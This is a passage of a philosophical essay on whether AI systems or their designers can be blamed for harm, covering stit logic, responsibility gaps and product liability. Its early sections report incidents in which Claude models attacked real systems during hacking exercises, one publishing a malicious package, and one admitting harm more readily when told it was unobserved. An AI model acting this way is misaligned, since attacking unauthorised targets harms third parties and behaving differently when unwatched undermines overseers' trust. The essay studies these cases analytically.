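With a neural network, investigators have to infer K and I from experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The company had first said that the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In the assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

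Anthropic used three other kinds of evidence, each of which might serve as a test for K. Its researchers changed the facts given to a model and reran it from some point in the record, asked it follow-up questions, and analysed its activations, the numerical states inside the network.

Rerunning the model comes closest to the logical definition, because it shows directly which differences between situations affect what the model does. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Follow-up questions were less reliable, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers. The analysis of activations gave only weak evidence that the model's statements might differ from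 its internal state.

A modeller could respond by using more than one K, perhaps one for what a system can report and another for what guides its actions. The moral or legal code would then have to specify which one matters for blame.

Ashton's account of intention starts from criminal law. A person directly intends whatever she aims at, including the means to her end, even if she does not desire it for its own sake and is unlikely to succeed. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Oblique intent covers side effects that the person knows are virtually certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money.

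Mythos 5's conduct in one of the incidents that Anthropic examined looks intentional by the standard of direct intent. The model needed an email address to publish a malicious software package. It tried to pay for a phone number to register one, failed, and found a free email provider instead. It changed the means but kept the same end, which in people is ordinary evidence of intention. The case also limits Broersen's claim that a machine's goals belong to its makers. People set the task, but the model chose the malicious package as a means, and the law counts means as intended.

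The stit definition of I, as truth throughout a set of situations, does not separate aims from side effects. If the passengers die in every situation in which the bomb explodes, the bomber intends their deaths in the same sense as he intends the explosion. That may be acceptable for a bomber, but the definition also implies that a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure the child, intends the injury. Ashton expects machines to do harm mostly through side effects, so the distinction matters here.

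Ashton also thought algorithms might be easier to judge than people, because an investigator can look inside them. But some systems trained by reinforcement learning never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so there is no record of what they foresaw. Looking inside a large network did not settle the matter in 2026 either, because Anthropic's findings from activations were weak.

### Would knowing and intending be enough?

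Suppose that investigators agreed that a machine had known and intended what it did. Philosophers would still disagree about whether to blame it.

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some machines can be blameworthy in a limited sense. It can be fitting to judge such a machine negatively, and to disapprove of it, for what its conduct reveals about it. This kind of blame requires neither anger nor punishment. They imagine a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. On a dark, narrow lane, while its passengers are deep in conversation, the taxi detects a man lying in the road, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. They argue that the taxi is blameworthy, as a human driver who did the same out of indifference would be.

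They understand indifference as lacking a desire for what is right or good, so they have to show that a taxi can have desires. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever seems likely to bring it about, and the taxi has such a disposition. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to produce such behaviour, and a designer can give a state that function. On a third, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, which fits reinforcement learning directly. Whether a taxi can have desires remains open only on the theory that desires are dispositions to have feelings.

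If any of the first three theories is right, a goal can come from a designer and still belong to the machine, contrary to Broersen's 2018 view. But Altehenger and colleagues' conclusion also depends on a controversial account of blame, which they assume for most of their argument. Their conclusion is also much weaker than the claim that machines deserve blame in every way that people do, so Broersen could accept it without giving up his own.

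In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) accepts that a machine may choose its actions but argues that it is not morally responsible for them, because its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind the choice. Courtenage compares the machine to a secretly manipulated person, who acts on her own desires but would not have them without the manipulator. Companies are artificial too, but Courtenage holds them responsible because their decisions depend on the free choices of their human members.

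The comparison with manipulation works well for the taxi, whose owner wanted profit and built it to want the same. It works less well for Mythos 5, because a manipulator normally knows what she is trying to bring about. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Courtenage allows an exception for machines whose design is abstract and general enough to leave them sufficient freedom, and trained networks may be moving towards meeting it. But a machine that acquires a desire by accident is not obviously freer than one that acquires it by design.

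A third approach is to deny that there is any hidden fact about responsibility. On this view, people ascribe intention and responsibility to one another as a social practice, much as they ascribe ownership of a house, and they could extend the practice to machines. They should do so wherever holding a machine responsible has good results, which is also the only good reason to hold people responsible.

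This would spare Broersen the question of whether machines really have minds, but he would still need K and I. Preventing the next overdose depends on knowing whether the robot had the information that the labels were wrong, because a robot that lacked it needs a better scanner, while one that had it and dispensed anyway needs different goals.

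## Machine, designer or no one: the responsibility gap

If nobody can fairly blame the robot, most people would look to blame whoever built it or switched it on. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
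2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control enough of what it does.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the machine itself.
4. Some harms therefore have no one who can fairly take the blame.

Matthias explains control with a candle. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man had no reason to expect it. In general, a manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining in a manual what the device will do, but it can't do this for a machine that goes on learning after the sale.

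In one of Matthias's examples, a more advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO experiments with its gait, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on.

Matthias thought that programmers had gradually lost control. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct every error. The builder of a symbolic system may not know the order in which it will apply its rules, but can still read and change them. With a neural network, people can only infer what it has learned from tests. If the network also learns while in use, the test results go out of date, and mistakes are part of how it learns. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

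Broersen hardly defends the claim that nobody can blame the machine. Lauwaert and Oimann give a reason in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*: blame makes sense only if its target can feel its effects in some way, and present machines cannot. This objection would not apply to the limited kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend, since it involves no punishment.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. In his view, the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to hold its programmers or commanding officer responsible, and it is hard to imagine punishing the weapon. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

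### What the designer knew

Broersen's approach casts doubt on the step about makers and operators. Designers who cannot control a machine's results still control the mechanism that forms its intentions, and REINS proposed tracing responsibility to that mechanism. If designers knowingly left a danger in place, their lack of control over what happened next does little to excuse them.

The hospital robot illustrates the definitions of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, though the case is not Broersen's own. Suppose the robot has a scanner, but its designer left the scan out of the normal routine to save time, knowing that one label in ten may be wrong. Months later a pharmacist swaps two labels, the robot dispenses, and the patient gets an overdose.

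The designer did not see to the overdose, because her design left open futures in which the labels were right. But she knew that the design did not rule out an overdose. In symbols, with *d* for the designer and φ for the overdose, [d]φ is false and φ ∧ K¬[d]¬φ is true, so she meets the passive epistemic condition. She also passes the stricter test of 2023, because she could have prevented the overdose by making the scan compulsory.

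The robot does not, because as far as it could tell, dispensing guaranteed a safe dose. With the values used earlier for dispensing and scanning, the doxastic ought required the designer to include the scan, so her blame is at the middle degree and the robot's is at the lowest.

This verdict depends on the order of events, as it did when the pharmacist attached the labels after the robot had committed to an action. Here the order is less arbitrary, because designers normally finish their work before the machine treats any patients. A bigger weakness is that the condition doesn't take into account the size of the risk. A designer who leaves in a one-in-a-million danger that she could have removed also meets the condition, and again only the doxastic ought can distinguish her from a designer who accepted a one-in-ten danger.

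Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. But he wrote that statistical knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, because the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors. The designer's case suggests that such knowledge can help. She does not know which bottle will carry the wrong label, but the one-in-ten figure is enough to make her omission a knowing one.

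The robot dog is a harder case because its makers may never have thought of galloping, though they surely knew that a robot which changes its own gait might hit someone. They knowingly failed to rule out the outcome if it is described as "the robot injures a child", but perhaps not if it is described as "the robot gallops into a child". The logic does not determine which description an investigator should use, and Matthias's argument is most convincing where only a very general description fits what the makers knew.

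### Two drunk drivers

Broersen had already considered people who take a risk without controlling the result. In *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen 2014), he describes two men who each drink ten beers and drive home very carefully, knowing they are taking a risk. After a kilometre the police stop the first man, measure 0.15 per cent alcohol in his blood, and fine him 300 euros. The second man has the same alcohol level, but after a kilometre he hits and kills someone crossing the road, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

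If the second man deserves more blame, he has had bad *moral luck*, meaning that chance has made him more blameworthy. Both men did the same thing up to the moment of the accident, so blaming him more conflicts with the principle that people are not responsible for what they cannot control.

Ordinary stit logic cannot describe what the two men did wrong, because neither guaranteed a death. Broersen therefore adds probabilities. The formula [a≥c]φ means that agent *a* makes a choice that *a* believes has at least a chance *c* of leading to φ. This chance is the sum of the probabilities that *a* assigns to the other agents' choices that would lead to φ. In the example, the driver thinks he has a 0.4 chance of being stopped and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone.

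Broersen also defines an *attempt*. An agent attempts φ if no other available choice gives φ a higher chance and at least one gives it a lower chance. The driver could have taken a taxi, which would have been safe, but he could also have made a choice even more likely to end in a collision. He is therefore negligent but does not attempt to hit anyone.

The moral and legal rules differ in what counts as a violation. V stands for a violation, as in the paper on *mens rea*, and □ means "whatever the agent does".

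- Morally, taking a risk of *k* or more is a violation whatever happens: □([a≥k]φ → [a≥1]V).
- Legally, it is a violation only if the bad outcome occurs: □([a≥k]φ → [a≥1](φ → V)).

Both drivers break the moral rule, as would a third driver who got home without incident. Broersen concludes that moral luck with respect to outcomes does not exist and that people believe in it because they confuse morality with law.

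He then shortens the legal formula to □([a≥1]φ → [a≥1]V), which he wrongly says is equivalent to the longer version. Under the short version, only an agent who makes the outcome *certain* commits a violation, so the driver who killed someone at a risk of 0.1 would not have committed one. Under the longer version the driver would have, as Broersen wanted.

Broersen gives two reasons why the law considers outcomes. Courts cannot inspect a driver's mind, and even when two drivers have identical blood tests, courts will suspect that the one who killed someone took the greater risk. The law also has to regulate a whole society, and a 300-euro fine after a death would send the wrong signal to other drivers. He admits that this involves some "scapegoat justice".

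The formulas do not prove his thesis, because he builds it into the definition of a moral prohibition. Someone who believes in moral luck would define the prohibition differently. The argument depends on the example, which is strong because it is hard to say what the second man did that the first did not.

Suppose two companies sell the same robot without the scan, and both know about the one label in ten. In one hospital a nurse happens to catch every wrong bottle, and in the other a patient dies. By the thesis, the two companies are equally at fault morally, although only one will end up in court. But CORDIS describes responsibility checking as tracing back from wrong outcomes, which would find only the unlucky company. The passive formulas of 2022 have the same limitation because they apply only once φ has happened. To find the lucky company, someone would have to check designs before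 any accident.

A designer judged by her own probabilities might, like the overconfident robot, escape responsibility if she never asked how often labels are wrong. Broersen saw this problem and suggested that the law also needs "normal" probabilities, the risk that an average person would see in the same choice, but he left them for later research. For a designer, the natural standard would be a competent engineer's estimate.

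### Parents, companies and training

The same paper briefly discusses responsibility for what others do. A father can be legally responsible for his children's wrongdoing, and a company for pollution, without being morally responsible. But Broersen thinks there may be some moral responsibility in both cases. The father brought his children up, so their acts derive remotely from his own, and the company's acts are somehow the acts of its employees. He thinks formal logic could clarify this kind of derived responsibility, but the paper gives no formula for it.

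A designer resembles the father, since she shaped an agent that now acts without her. Sparrow draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, writing that holding programmers responsible for an autonomous machine would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. The comparison supports him if the maker has given up control of the machine. But a company that can monitor its robots and update their software every week is more like a parent whose child still lives at home.

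Training creates a more serious difficulty because nobody wrote the rule in a trained network that led to the harm. REINS tied its method to symbolic AI, and of the machines that learn, Matthias worried least about symbolic ones. Broersen's method therefore works best for the machines that give the least reason to fear a responsibility gap.

An investigator can still ask what the developers knew when they trained and released the network. They usually knew that it would sometimes fail, and they could have prevented every failure by not releasing it. But then the passive epistemic condition holds for almost any harm a network causes, so it no longer separates careless developers from careful ones. Only an estimate of the risk can do that, which developers may not have for behaviour they did not anticipate, like the biased reasoning for which Anthropic found no single root cause.

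Responsibility is also hard to trace when many people each contribute a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the interface was bad, and the testing and follow-up of accident reports were inadequate. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Each failure might have been harmless without the others.

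Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish such cases from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were morally responsible, and the problem was to find out who was responsible for what.

The stit definitions blur this distinction. If no one working on the Therac-25 could alone have guaranteed the patients' safety, then none of them is responsible under the 2023 definition, which creates a responsibility gap where the responsible people were only hard to identify. The 2022 definition goes to the other extreme and includes everyone who knew they were not guaranteeing safety. Broersen's probabilities might allow a middle position, because an investigator could ask how large a risk each person knowingly accepted. In the 2014 paper, however, he judges only one person's choice at a time.

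### Is there a gap at all?

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They hold that when a machine does harm, either the harm is a blameless accident or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are *indirectly* to blame. In *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024), they compare indirect blame to that of a driver who is too drunk to control his car when he crashes but is to blame for having got into it. With machines, a person makes the earlier mistake and the machine does the harm, just as someone who sabotages a car can be to blame for another driver's accident.

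They also argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

This refutes less than it seems to. Matthias needs to claim only that a machine did serious harm, that people want someone to answer for it, and that nobody fairly can. These claims are consistent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call such a case an accident, and Matthias himself noted that society collectively bears the loss when an accident is nobody's fault. They still disagree about whether the victims are owed more than that. Sparrow thinks the families of people killed in war are owed more, which makes it hard to call a death an accident when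 the weapon picked its own target.

Their positive proposal is more useful. A machine has a *control gap* if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes people to unacceptable risk. The people who make and regulate it have a duty to prevent this. They can improve the machine, give human operators meaningful control over it, add safety barriers such as a compulsory scan, or restrict where it may operate.

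A control gap can exist before anything goes wrong, and the people who create it are already to blame. This agrees with Broersen's view of the two drivers and would apply to the lucky robot company. The two approaches could also support each other, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks provide a duty that designers can violate, and Broersen's formulas can express what the designers knew when they violated it.

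Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the gap for a different reason. Like others who treat responsibility as a social practice, he thinks it is flexible enough to cover new technologies. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace such disagreements to an older one about whether people hold someone responsible because she is responsible, or she is responsible because of how people hold one another responsible. Those who put practice first have to explain why small children would not become morally responsible if most people started treating them as if they were. In his definitions, Broersen puts the facts about the agent first, as Matthias does, but the two disagree about what the facts about designers show.

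In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap, which he and Hindriks had earlier rejected, with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* exists when it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* exists when control is wrongly distributed. Broersen's responsibility checker, if someone built it, would address epistemic gaps, but correcting control misalignments requires changes to machines and to the organisations that run them.

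Gong (2025) would close the gap by assigning responsibility to people who voluntarily did what made the situation uncontrollable and expected to benefit from it. The maker of the galloping dog would then be responsible, whether or not it could have foreseen the accident. This seems harsh as a rule about blame, but it is a familiar way to decide who pays compensation.

The European Union's revised 2024 Product Liability Directive extends manufacturers' liability for defective products to software, including AI systems, and injured people do not have to prove fault. Member states are still bringing it into force in December 2026. Germany's rules start on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), and Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed date for Sweden. If a court found the hospital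 robot defective, the patient could therefore claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing what the designer knew about the labels.
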